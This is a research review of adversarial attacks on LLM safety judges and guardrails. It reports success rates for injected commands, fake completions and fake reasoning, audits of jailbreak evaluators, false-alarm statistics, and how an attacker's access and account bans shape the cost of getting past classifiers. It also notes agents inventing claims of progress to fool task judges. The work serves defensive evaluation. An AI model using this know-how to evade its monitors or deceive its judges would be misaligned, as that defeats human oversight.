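False claims may carry over better than commands. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task from its written reasoning and visual evidence of its actions. Invented claims of progress in the reasoning raised the false positive rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Changes that only made the agent sound more competent raised it by 5 to 10 points. o4-mini and gpt-5-mini were more robust, apparently because they relied more on the visual evidence. Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference between claims and mere commentary in safety judging. A safety judge can check a claim that a text is harmless by reading the text, but it cannot check a claim about who asked for the text or why.

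None of these experiments measures how often a command to return "safe" reverses a safety judge's correct verdict on a harmful answer. A direct test would add the command to harmful answers that the judge already flags and count the reversals under a realistic safety rubric. It should also add the command to harmless answers, because a judge could resist the attack by flagging every text that mentions a verdict.

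### Judge size, reasoning and newer models

In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, the four types of attack had average success rates of 50% to 68% against three open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Developers have since replaced all five models, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. The averages also include some attacks in which the attacker could change the judge's own instructions. A plain command succeeded 42.3% of the time on average when the attacker controlled only the judged text, and 58.7% when the attacker could change the instructions.

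Size could explain the gap between the open models and the other two, but it doesn't explain the differences among the open models. Llama 3.2, the smallest of them with 3 billion parameters, was the least vulnerable, with an average success rate of 53%. Gemma 3 averaged 66% with 4 billion parameters and 62% with 27 billion, but the larger version did worse on changed verdicts, averaging 45% compared with 30%. Maloyan also found the open models consistently more vulnerable than the proprietary ones, so differences in training may explain more than size does.

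RobustJudge makes a closer comparison between two sizes of JudgeLM, a model fine-tuned for judging. Attacks had an average pointwise success rate of 76.67% against the version with 7 billion parameters and 62.26% against the one with 13 billion. Success against the larger version still ranged from 27% to 96% depending on the attack, and the much larger gpt-oss-120B did worse than either JudgeLM model. Fine-tuning for judging didn't help consistently, since the average success rate was 75.63% against general open models and 75.50% against fine-tuned judges. These results fit the theoretical prediction that influence failures need not become rarer as judges grow.

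The evidence on whether reasoning protects judges is also mixed. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that reason before answering were more accurate and more consistent under several kinds of bias. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, had no consistent advantage under attack. Both results could be correct, because bias tests mostly measure whether irrelevant features distract a judge, whereas an embedded instruction can redirect its reasoning.

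*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges that assess whether answers are correct, suggests that longer reasoning can make a weak judge easier to steer, because each extra token gives an adversarial persona another chance to influence it. Qwen3-14B had a very small reasoning budget, and its accuracy varied by only 0.08 percentage points across six such personas. Phi-4-mini had a large budget, and its accuracy fell from 87.61% to 75.70% under a strict persona because it began marking correct answers as wrong. The study did not test judges on harmful text, where a stricter judge would at least err towards flagging too much.

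Newer judges seem better at noticing text that addresses them. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) gave judges 300 pairs of answers and added one of three messages to the wrong answer in each pair: a note claiming that someone had verified it, a fake system message, or a plain assertion that it was correct. Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% with the note. According to the paper, Haiku probably treated the note as evidence against the answer. Because the note always accompanied the wrong answer, suspicion alone could raise accuracy even if Haiku assessed the content no better. In a guardrail, that suspicion would catch some attacks but also flag harmless articles that quote them.

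The same paper tested judges on 80 pairs that researchers had written to exploit known biases. GPT-5.6 and Opus, Anthropic's larger model, chose correctly in 96% to 98% of cases, compared with 76.2% for Haiku. But GPT-5.6 and Opus were still very sensitive to emotional tone. When the researchers rewrote answers in an angry tone while keeping the content, only 9% of GPT-5.6's verdicts stayed the same in a test without reasoning. When the tone was sad, about 42% of Opus's verdicts stayed the same. A quality judge might reasonably mark down an angry answer, so these figures don't directly measure how often a judge would miss harm.

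### What combining adds

An attacker with two techniques can try them separately on copies of the same text or put both into one copy. If they succeed on shares a and b of texts, the share on which at least one succeeds has fixed limits:

max(a, b) ≤ share where either succeeds ≤ min(1, a + b)

If one technique succeeds on 30% of texts and another on 20%, at least one of them succeeds on between 30% and 50% of texts. The total is 30% if the weaker technique works only where the stronger one does, and 50% if they never work on the same text. If they succeed independently, the total is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

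Gao's results for four benign framings can be compared with what we would expect if the framings succeeded independently. For Phi-3.5-mini, independence predicts that about 80% of its correct verdicts would be flipped by at least one framing. The actual figure was 57.1%, so the framings flipped many of the same verdicts. For the HarmBench classifier, independence predicts 3.7% and the result was 3.4%, which suggests little overlap. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two techniques disturb the same step, because almost any change can flip a verdict that was already close to the threshold.

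These limits do not apply when an attacker puts several techniques into one text, because one technique can make another less effective. The table gives pairwise success rates on translation from RobustJudge's comparison of judge prompts, which includes two individual techniques and the combined attack.

| Judge | Prompt | Fake completion | Fake reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | Simple | 12.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
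| Qwen2.5-7B | Simple | 5.0% | 15.8% | 14.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Simple | 37.5% | 40.8% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Simple | 6.7% | 25.0% | 11.7% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | Arena-Hard | 3.3% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arena-Hard | 39.2% | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 96.3% | 1.7% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | Google Vertex | 7.1% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
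| Qwen2.5-7B | Google Vertex | 27.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Google Vertex | 49.2% | 33.3% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Google Vertex | 73.3% | 0.0% | 55.0% |

In nine of the twelve rows, the combined attack did worse than the better of the two individual techniques. In the other three, it did better by less than two percentage points. The percentages are all multiples of 1/240, so each probably comes from 240 verdicts, too few to distinguish such small gains from chance. Averaged over the table, the fake completion succeeded 30% of the time and the combined attack 24%. The combined attack ranked first in the main experiment, but these results show that it doesn't with every judge prompt.

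Combining techniques looked more useful against a prompt that Li and colleagues had tuned to resist fake completions. With that prompt, Mistral-7B failed on 14% of fake completions but 38% of combined attacks. A defence against one technique may leave the others effective, so an attacker has more reason to combine techniques when the defender has prepared for the obvious ones.

Maloyan and Namiot also directly compared a plain command, the same kind of command after a string of rare words, and a relevant-looking introduction followed by a break in the pattern of the text and then the command.

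| Judge | Plain command | With rare words | Fuller combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% |

The fuller combination raised success by 9 or 10 points against three judges, made almost no difference against Gemma 3 4B, and lowered success by 12 points against Llama 3.2 3B. The gains are less certain than they look because each figure comes from 200 attempts, so sampling error can be as large as 7 points in either direction, more than the paper's margins of 3 to 5 points. By task, the combination added about 6 points on code review and on a benchmark of model answers, where the plain command succeeded about 40% of the time, but nothing on two preference tasks where the command already succeeded more than 60%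 of the time. Extra techniques seem to help most when the plain command often fails.

Rare words lowered success against every judge, even though the winning entry in a public Kaggle competition had combined them with a command. The competition rewarded essays that made several judges disagree. An attack that misleads only some judges suits that goal, but it is a poor choice for getting past one particular judge.

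The added material may have made the command less effective by making it conspicuous, as the verification note seems to have done with Haiku. It may also have made the text too hard for a small model to follow, which could explain why the fuller combination failed more often against Llama 3.2 3B. The experiments don't separate these explanations, but asking the judge to restate the command would help distinguish them.

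Combining techniques from different families of evasion can cause interference in similar ways. Encoding hides an instruction or excuse from the judge along with the harm. Long filler reduces the judge's attention to an embedded instruction as well as to the harm, although irrelevant text helped raise scores in a single case on a commercial judge. The effects of two techniques are more likely to add up if the techniques disrupt different steps and neither removes what the other needs. A long document with a respectable introduction might meet both conditions, since the introduction explains the document's purpose and the length dilutes the harmful part.

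Researchers can tell whether a combined attack depends on all its parts only if they test the parts separately as well as together. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the refusal that misled GPT-4o-mini also presented the answer as hypothetical, and the university framing that misled Llama Guard 4 also claimed that the answer belonged to an authorised security exercise. Zhou and colleagues did not test these parts separately, so either effect could come from one part alone or depend on both.

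## Audits of judges against human labels

In most of the tests on stored answers, researchers already knew which answers were harmful, so they could recognise a wrong verdict. Jailbreak researchers usually don't know this and rely on a judge to count successful attacks. Almost every jailbreak paper reports an attack success rate obtained this way, according to Gao, and researchers rarely check the judge.

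The measurement is therefore circular, because the judge's false alarms count as successful attacks and its misses count as successful defences. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) reports that vulnerability scores from Garak, a widely used vulnerability scanner for language models, can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the evaluator. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that unreliable judging, small datasets and inconsistent methods can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

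### An audit of answers produced by attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for more than 6,000 answers to test how far judges can be trusted in such studies. The study put a random sample of 100 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests to four chatbots: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B, and Gemma models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters.

They used five attack methods. Direct prompting sends the request unchanged and samples several answers. GCG adds a string of tokens optimised to make the chatbot start complying. GCG-REINFORCE runs a similar search but uses a judge's scores as feedback. PAIR has a second language model revise the request repeatedly. Best-of-N randomly changes characters in the request and tries again, in this case up to 10,000 times.

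People scored each answer from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for the rest. They reviewed 90 of the labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

Developers normally validate a judge on a fixed set of answers, and the audit describes three ways in which the answers in a jailbreak study differ from that set. Attack shift occurs because adversarial prompts can distort answers until they no longer resemble the harmful text the judge learned to recognise. Model shift occurs because each chatbot has its own style, so a judge validated on one chatbot may misjudge another's answers. Data shift occurs because some subjects are harder to judge than others, as subtle propaganda may be compared with explicit violence.

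To measure accuracy, the researchers balanced the data so that half the answers for each pairing of chatbot and attack were harmful. That left 2,746 answers, on which random guessing would be about 50% accurate. The table shows the accuracy of four judges, all developed for safety evaluation. The last two columns cover only the answers on which the other three judges did badly.

| Judge | All answers | Other three all wrong | Only one of the other three right |
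|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 59% | 30% | 45% |
| JailJudge | 56% | 18% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% | 17% | 34% |
| Aegis-Guard | 51% | 23% | 35% |

Accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and chatbot. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Researchers therefore can't assume that a judge's error rate measured on one combination holds for others.

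A different threshold would not have helped much. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG.

A vote among the judges would not solve the problem either. When the other judges were wrong, each judge's accuracy fell to 30% or less, whereas it would have stayed about the same if their errors were independent. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, also found that majority voting helped only marginally in general judging, where judges tended to approve nearly everything. It proposed treating an output as suspect if even a few judges flagged it.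 In a jailbreak study whose main problem is false alarms, that rule would make things worse by counting more false alarms as successful jailbreaks.

### Why another audit found 88%

The HarmBench classifier did far better in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), which compared six evaluators. The classifier agreed with human labels on 88.3% of 400 answers, and JADES, which breaks each harmful request into weighted sub-questions, agreed on 92.3%. The five attacks used to produce those answers included GCG and PAIR, so attack shift alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 88% and 59%.

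Much of the gap probably comes from how the answers were selected for the first audit. To save effort, people labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT, another trained judge, had flagged. This removes most of the answers that are easy for judges to classify.

An audit can understate a judge's accuracy if people label only the answers that another judge flagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a judge catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 90 of the 900 harmless ones. It is right about 900 of the 1,000 answers, so its accuracy is 90%. If people label only the 180 answers it flagged, half turn out to be harmful. An identical second judge would flag all 180 and be right about half, so its accuracy in an audit of those answers would be 50%.

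The four judges differed from StrongREJECT, but the more their errors resembled its errors, the closer to 50% this selection would push them. The audit is therefore strong evidence that a second judge adds little once a first one has flagged an answer, but much weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that judges are barely better than a coin flip in adversarial evaluations.

Mu's second dataset helps to separate this effect from the difficulty of the material. It has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini with all explicit refusals removed. That also removes many easy cases, but nobody chose the answers based on whether a judge had flagged them. JADES was right about 95.2% of them, and a version of StrongREJECT that gives a general model a rubric was right about 93.0%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because only 73 of the answers were successful jailbreaks, and a judge that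 labelled every answer unsuccessful would have been right about 78%. Both judges were still well above chance.

Mu's comparison is also limited because both datasets are small and entirely in English, and each comes from a paper that proposed one of the evaluators. However, JADES did best on both, including the one its developers did not build.

Some of the errors in both audits may come from different definitions of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the chatbot tried to comply, even if the instructions would fail in practice. StrongREJECT's rubric gives more credit to specific and convincing answers, and JailbreakRadar's counts indirect or incomplete help. A judge can therefore apply its own definition correctly and still differ from the audit's labels. Even perfect agreement with those labels would show only that a judge can detect compliance, which is easier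 to establish than whether an answer would help someone cause harm.

The March 2026 version of the audit *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the number of labelled answers as both 6,642 and 6,442. The larger number is probably right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 answers and others labelled 4,272, which adds up to 6,642. The paper's abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, also gives 6,642.

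A bigger problem is that the paper's counts of harmful and harmless answers don't match its percentages. It reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642, so either the counts or the percentages must be swapped. The paper also says there were fewer answers at each higher level of harm, which suggests that 22% were harmful. But it calls the split "relatively balanced", which fits neither reading.

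### How repeated attempts collect false alarms

Most studies count a request as a success if the judge flags any of the answers it produced. This makes false alarms accumulate. If a chatbot gives only harmless answers and the judge wrongly flags each one with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − f)^N

If an attack makes 10,000 attempts on each request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success per request. Across 100 requests, the attack would score about 63% against a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer. This assumes the errors are independent. Answers to the same request often resemble each other, so real false alarms would probably cluster on fewer requests.

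*A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a comparison in which Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag independently has a 22% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 92%. Clustering also weakens this remedy, because ten similar answers may all be false alarms for the same reason.

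Attacks that use a judge's score as feedback, such as GCG-REINFORCE, may also keep prompts that score well only because the judge wrongly flags their answers. The audit found no clear rise in human-rated harm as the attacks were optimised, but no consistent rise in judge scores either. Because it included only flagged answers, most of which were probably not refusals, it could not show how much optimisation helped an attack get past the chatbot's refusal.

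### Correcting for precision

The audit uses the correction that Gao also proposes, multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision:

(flagged / attempts) × (flagged and harmful / flagged) = flagged and harmful / attempts

Suppose a judge flags 600 of 1,000 answers as harmful, for a reported rate of 60%, and its precision is 0.5. Only 300 of the flags are right, so the corrected rate is 30%. This correction removes the false alarms but doesn't account for any harmful answers among the 400 that the judge passed. The true rate is 30% if none of those 400 is harmful, 40% if 100 are, and 70% if all are. Labelling more flagged answers would make the precision estimate more reliable, but it couldn't narrow that range.

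The correction is also only as accurate as the precision figure. The audit's split can be read in two ways, which put StrongREJECT's precision on the labelled answers at either 22% or 78%. The same reported rate of 60% would become 13% at the lower precision and 47% at the higher.

Correcting for precision alone can make an estimate worse. On Mu's second dataset, the judge from JailbreakBench had a precision of 64.7%. The published scores imply that it flagged 85 answers, 55 of them correctly, and missed 18 of the 73 successful jailbreaks. Correcting for precision would therefore change the estimate from 85 to 55, which is further from 73.

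| Estimate | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the judge | 85 / 330 | 25.8% |
| Corrected for precision | 55 / 330 | 16.7% |
| According to people | 73 / 330 | 22.1% |

The false alarms and the misses had partly cancelled out. Removing only the false alarms moved the estimate further from the human figure.

### Missed jailbreaks

For some judges, the main problem is missed jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) validated its automated evaluator on 600 human-labelled examples from four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The evaluator wrongly flagged 2.3% of answers that were not jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of jailbreaks. It missed 33% of jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a model jailbroken equally often in both fields would look safer in biology.

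If p is the true success rate, r the judge's recall and f its false alarm rate, the rate it reports is:

reported rate = p × r + (1 − p) × f

With the leaderboard's figures, r is 0.764 and f is 0.023. If attacks really succeed half the time, the evaluator reports a success rate of about 39%, and 97% of the successes it reports are real. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, it reports about 3%, and only 25% of the reported successes are real. A judge's precision therefore depends on how often the chatbot complies, even when the judge stays the same. The evaluator understates success rates above about 9% and overstates those below it.

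Solving the equation for p gives a correction for both kinds of error:

p = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

For a reported rate of 39.35%, this correction recovers the true rate of 50%. AICET also corrected for both kinds of error, using five human-labelled datasets, and reduced the maximum error in its estimates to 1.2%, but this was in general judging, where no attacker changes r and f. The method also requires people to label some of the answers that the judge passed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided this labelling because most of the passed answers were refusals.

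Reported success rates near f are hard to interpret, even after correction. If the leaderboard's evaluator reported a 2% success rate for a well-defended model, the formula would give a negative number, and every recorded success could be a false alarm.

### Which results survive

Comparisons between attacks are safer than absolute rates, as long as the judge makes the same errors on both. In that case, the equation for the reported rate gives:

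difference in reported rates = (r − f) × difference in true rates

If the judge makes errors at the same rates on two attacks, the better attack still ranks first, although with the leaderboard's evaluator a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 15. But attack shift means that the error rates may differ between the attacks, and then even the ranking can be wrong, especially when the true difference is small. For example, if an automated judge scored the mixed-language attacks on Llama 3.1, a higher false alarm rate on mixed-language answers could account for part of their nine-point advantage over English.

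The same problem affects claims about defences. Retraining a chatbot can change the style of its answers and therefore the judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that judges may do even worse on the output of Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to produce meaningless text when it meets unsafe content, though the audit did not test any defences. A guardrail that blocks requests is less of a problem, because a blocked request produces no answer for the judge to misjudge.

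Tests on text with known labels, such as those by Gao and by Eiras and colleagues, let researchers count a judge's errors without relying on another judge. Tests of request filters can do the same if people have labelled the requests. Neither kind of test measures how often an attack gets a harmful answer out of a chatbot.

To estimate both kinds of judge error, people have to label random samples of the answers the judge flagged and of those it passed. The sample of passed answers has to be large when harm is rare. If people find nothing harmful in 100 passed answers, up to about 3% of all passed answers could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. For a model that attackers seldom break, those misses could outnumber the successful attacks that the judge caught.

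## How limited access changes the cost of an attack

Most of the experiments described so far show that some text misleads a judge, but not how much work it takes an attacker to find that text. This depends largely on what the attacker can see. Someone who has a judge's weights can calculate which changes to a text would help, whereas someone using a commercial chatbot may learn only that the system has blocked a request.

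### Four levels of access

An attacker who has the judge's weights can run it on their own computer as often as they like, without anyone noticing. They can also compute gradients, which estimate how much each small change to the text would raise or lower the judge's score, so they can compare thousands of possible changes in a single calculation. The weights of Llama Guard, WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier are public.

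If the main model is open too, the attacker doesn't need to evade a guardrail. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that people with an open model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals and disable any monitoring around it. The report is from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

An attacker who sees only scores has no gradients and must test changes one at a time, but each test shows how far the text is from the threshold. Suppose the judge flags any text that scores above 0.5, and two versions of a harmful text score 0.93 and 0.91. The judge flags both, but the attacker can see that the second is closer to passing. A written rationale can reveal more, because it may identify the passage that led to the verdict.

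With label-only access, the attacker can't tell those two versions apart and learns something only when a verdict changes. A yes/no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and the average falls to about 0.08 bits if the judge flags 99% of attempts. In a chatbot with several safeguards, the attacker may not know which one produced a refusal.

An attacker with no feedback has to prepare the text in advance and can't tell whether it worked. For example, an operator might review conversations afterwards without telling the user. The attacker can still use techniques that work on many judges, or develop an attack on an open model and hope it transfers.

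An operator can hide scores with almost no loss to ordinary users, who need only the verdict. Hiding the verdict is much harder, because a guardrail reveals it by blocking the request. A monitor that acts later can keep its verdict secret, but the user already has the answer by the time it acts.

### One classifier, several levels of access

Gao's attacks on the HarmBench classifier roughly match these levels. The four benign framings cover the two lowest levels, because an attacker without feedback must pick one framing, at best the most effective, while an attacker who sees the labels can try all four on each answer.

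Gao then used the classifier's scores to guide a search through a fixed set of framings, and finally used the classifier's weights to optimise a short string of added tokens. The harmful part of the answer stayed the same throughout.

| What the attacker sees | Answers tested | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All those correctly flagged, about 263 | 1.5% |
| Labels | The same answers | 3.4% |
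| Scores | 15 | 6.7% (1 answer) |
| Weights | 30 that the classifier flagged with confidence | 70% (21 answers) |

The samples are too different for the table to show a steady rise. One flip in 15 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 32%. If scores gave no advantage and the true rate were still 3.4%, the chance of at least one flip among 15 answers would be 40%. Gao's result therefore can't show whether scores help.

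The result with weights is much clearer, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 86%. This is well above the range for scores, even though the classifier had flagged the answers with confidence. Gao also gave the attack a small computing budget and regards 70% as a lower bound. But the nine answers on which the attack failed still had a probability of harm of at least 0.93, so it had made little progress on them.

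Some of the jump from 6.7% to 70% may come from the form of the attack. Gao used scores only to choose among prepared framings, while the attack with access to weights could add almost any tokens. A search guided by scores might do much better if it could also add those tokens. To isolate the effect of access, a researcher would have to give every attacker the same answers, permitted changes and budget, and vary only what each attacker can see.

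### Why yes/no feedback is expensive

Suppose an attacker has a disguise that gets 10% of harmful texts past a judge, and wants to know whether a revised version gets 12% past. With label-only access, the attacker has to try both versions on many texts and compare the pass rates. The number of trials needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

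Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (a power of 80%) of detecting a real one. With rates of 10% and 12%, n is about 3,800, or 7,600 trials for the whole comparison. The same relative improvement is much harder to detect when the judge is stronger:

| Pass rates compared | Trials of each version |
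|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 |
| 1% and 1.2% | 43,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.12% | 430,000 |

Each trial should use a different text, because repeating a text gives no new information if the judge always returns the same verdict on it. An attacker who sees scores can use far fewer texts, because comparing scores can show which version of the attack is better even when the judge flags both texts.

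These figures overstate how many trials a pragmatic attacker needs, because an attacker, unlike a scientist trying to avoid false findings, can accept some wrong choices and correct them later. If two versions of an attack have pass rates of 10% and 12%, picking the better one 80% of the time takes about 350 trials of each rather than 3,800. A change that raises the pass rate from 10% to 30% is also much easier to notice than one that raises it to 12%. Label-only access therefore hinders an attacker who relies on gradual improvement more than one who finds a single very effective idea.

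### Queries and accounts

The queries themselves may be cheap, but the attacker also risks losing the account. If an operator closes an account after k flags, the expected cost of an attack is:

cost = N × (c + f × A / k)

Suppose an attack takes N = 100,000 queries at a price of c = $0.01 each, the guardrail flags a share f = 0.5 of them, and each new account costs A = $20. These figures are invented.

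| Flags before closure | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts | Cost of queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $21,000 |
| 500 | 100 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| 5,000 | 10 | $200 | $1,000 | $1,200 |

If the operator closes each account after 50 flags, accounts make up 95% of the attack's cost, so the closure rule matters far more than the price of queries. If closure comes after 1,000 flags, the attacker spends the same on accounts as on queries. A stronger judge also makes the attack more expensive: with closure after 50 flags, a judge that flags 90% of the queries rather than half raises the number of accounts needed to 1,800 and the total cost to $37,000.

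The defender loses this advantage if attackers can replace accounts cheaply. At $1 per account, the total cost of an attack under the strictest rule falls from $21,000 to $2,000. Operators therefore have to stop attackers from evading bans. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) describes a public programme in which OpenAI rewards people who report ways to evade suspensions, bans or its measures against automated use. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in separate private campaigns.

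A strict limit can also harm ordinary users. At the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on live traffic, a user who sends 100 harmless requests a day would reach 50 flags in a little under three years. But false alarms are not spread evenly, and *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions. A chemist who sends the same number of requests with a false alarm rate of 2% would reach 50 flags in 25 days. A limit on the share of flagged requests, or on flags within a short period, would be fairer than a lifetime total.

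AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in 2026 that an automated attack with label-only access produced universal jailbreaks against guardrails at Anthropic and OpenAI. The test accounts were exempt from bans, and AISI expects repeated flags would probably have got standard accounts banned. It advises defenders to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a guardrail that assesses each interaction alone has difficulty detecting such an attack. It also recommends several layers of defence, so that the system doesn't depend on one safeguard that an attacker can target directly.

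A per-account limit implements only part of that advice. In the $21,000 example, no account has more than 50 flags, which may not look alarming on its own. An operator who compares accounts could notice that a thousand of them are sending similar texts and close them all long before the attacker finishes.

### Transfer from an open model

An attacker can avoid most of these costs by developing attacks on a model that nobody monitors, then transferring them to the target. Suppose an attacker develops 20 attacks on an open judge, and each has a 5% chance of working on a hosted one. If those chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.95^20).

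The attacker would receive at most 20 flags, fewer than the strictest limit in the example allows. Queries and accounts would cost about $20 instead of $21,000, though the attacker would still pay for the work on the open judge. Even a low transfer rate could therefore make secret weights and account limits much less effective.

However, the attacks' chances of success may not be independent. Twenty attacks that exploit the same weakness in the open judge could all fail if the hosted judge lacks that weakness. An attacker without feedback also can't tell which of the 20 worked.

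Gao leaves transfer between judges to future work, so the 70% result may not carry over to a classifier with secret weights. Li and colleagues' test of quality judges offers some evidence that attacks can transfer, since the same combined attack ranked first against four of the judges. In *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast, the guest describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that also worked on frontier systems. Those attacks targeted models that answer requests rather than judge them, and the podcast's description gives no success rate. The most useful missing figure is how often an attack on an open safety classifier also works on a hosted guardrail.

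Attacks should be more likely to transfer between judges that make similar errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores two separate classifiers gave to jailbreak attempts were more closely correlated than the scores of a classifier and a detector that reads the main model's internal activity. Attacks could therefore transfer more easily to a hosted guardrail trained from a public model on public data than to one that works differently, although the study did not test transfer.

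### Getting past both the model and the judge

An attacker who wants a harmful answer from a guarded chatbot has to get the main model to write it and the answer judge to pass it. As with a filter on requests, the two chances multiply. If the model complies with 20% of requests and the judge passes 10% of the resulting answers, the attack succeeds 2% of the time. Getting past both is therefore at least as hard as getting past the more difficult one, and usually harder.

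The calculation is correct only if the 10% comes from answers that this attack produced. In practice, researchers often measure a judge on one set of answers and a chatbot on another, then multiply the results as if the two were independent. They rarely are, because some requests are easier for an attacker at both stages. Suppose half the requests sound fairly innocent. The model complies with 36% of these, and the judge passes 18% of the answers. For the other half, the rates are 4% and 2%. The averages are still 20% and 10%, but the attack now succeeds 3.3% of the time:

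½ × (0.36 × 0.18) + ½ × (0.04 × 0.02) = 0.033

The model and the judge may also share a weakness, especially if a developer built both from the same base model. A framing that works on the model could then also work on the judge, if the answer still contains it.

A disguise that hides the harm from the judge can also make the main model worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4, a large Anthropic model, hard multiple-choice science questions under each. The model got 74.2% right without a disguise, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the attacks removed about half and 85% of the model's advantage over guessing. An attacker who gets past every safeguard may therefore receive a much less reliable answer, though the difference between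 the two attacks suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

Results from the 2025 red-team programme show how much each layer can add. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives success rates on a random 10% of the participants' requests:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and a request classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and classifiers for requests and answers | 0.5% |

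The answer classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that had succeeded against the other two layers. Determining whether the layers failed independently would also require knowing how often the answer classifier stops attacks without the request classifier. The 16% success rate against an unprotected model is surprisingly low. According to the paper, this is probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards, so even a fully compliant model often gave no harmful answer.

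With two barriers, an attacker also needs more trials to learn whether a change to a disguise helps. If a disguise gets past each barrier 10% of the time and the two are independent, it gets past both only 1% of the time. Detecting a one-fifth increase in the success rate then takes about 43,000 trials of each version instead of 3,800. The defender loses this advantage if the system shows which barrier stopped an attempt, because the attacker can then work on one at a time.

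### Red-team programmes

Calculations like these leave out human ingenuity, which red-team programmes test by paying people to attack a system. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic ran one through the company HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active. They tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report.

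Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards, though nine reports answered more than six questions with at least half the detail. No report matched that model's full detail on more than five questions, and the best participant matched it on six across all their reports.

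The participants had some advantages over real attackers. Anthropic described the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed before letting them try again. But the task was unrealistically hard in one respect, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and no company could have deployed it. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or roughly $20 per estimated hour. Participants could earn their reward with answers that gave half the full detail, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

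Participants who submitted the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading. The grader was itself a judge model, a language model that scored each answer by checking it against a list of expected details. Some participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored points because of their length. The researchers believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores indicated, so the programme probably overstated how much harmful information participants obtained.

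A fault in the surrounding software, rather than an error by the classifiers, explained one reported attack that at first seemed to succeed on everything. Such faults can help attackers however accurate a judge is on stored text.

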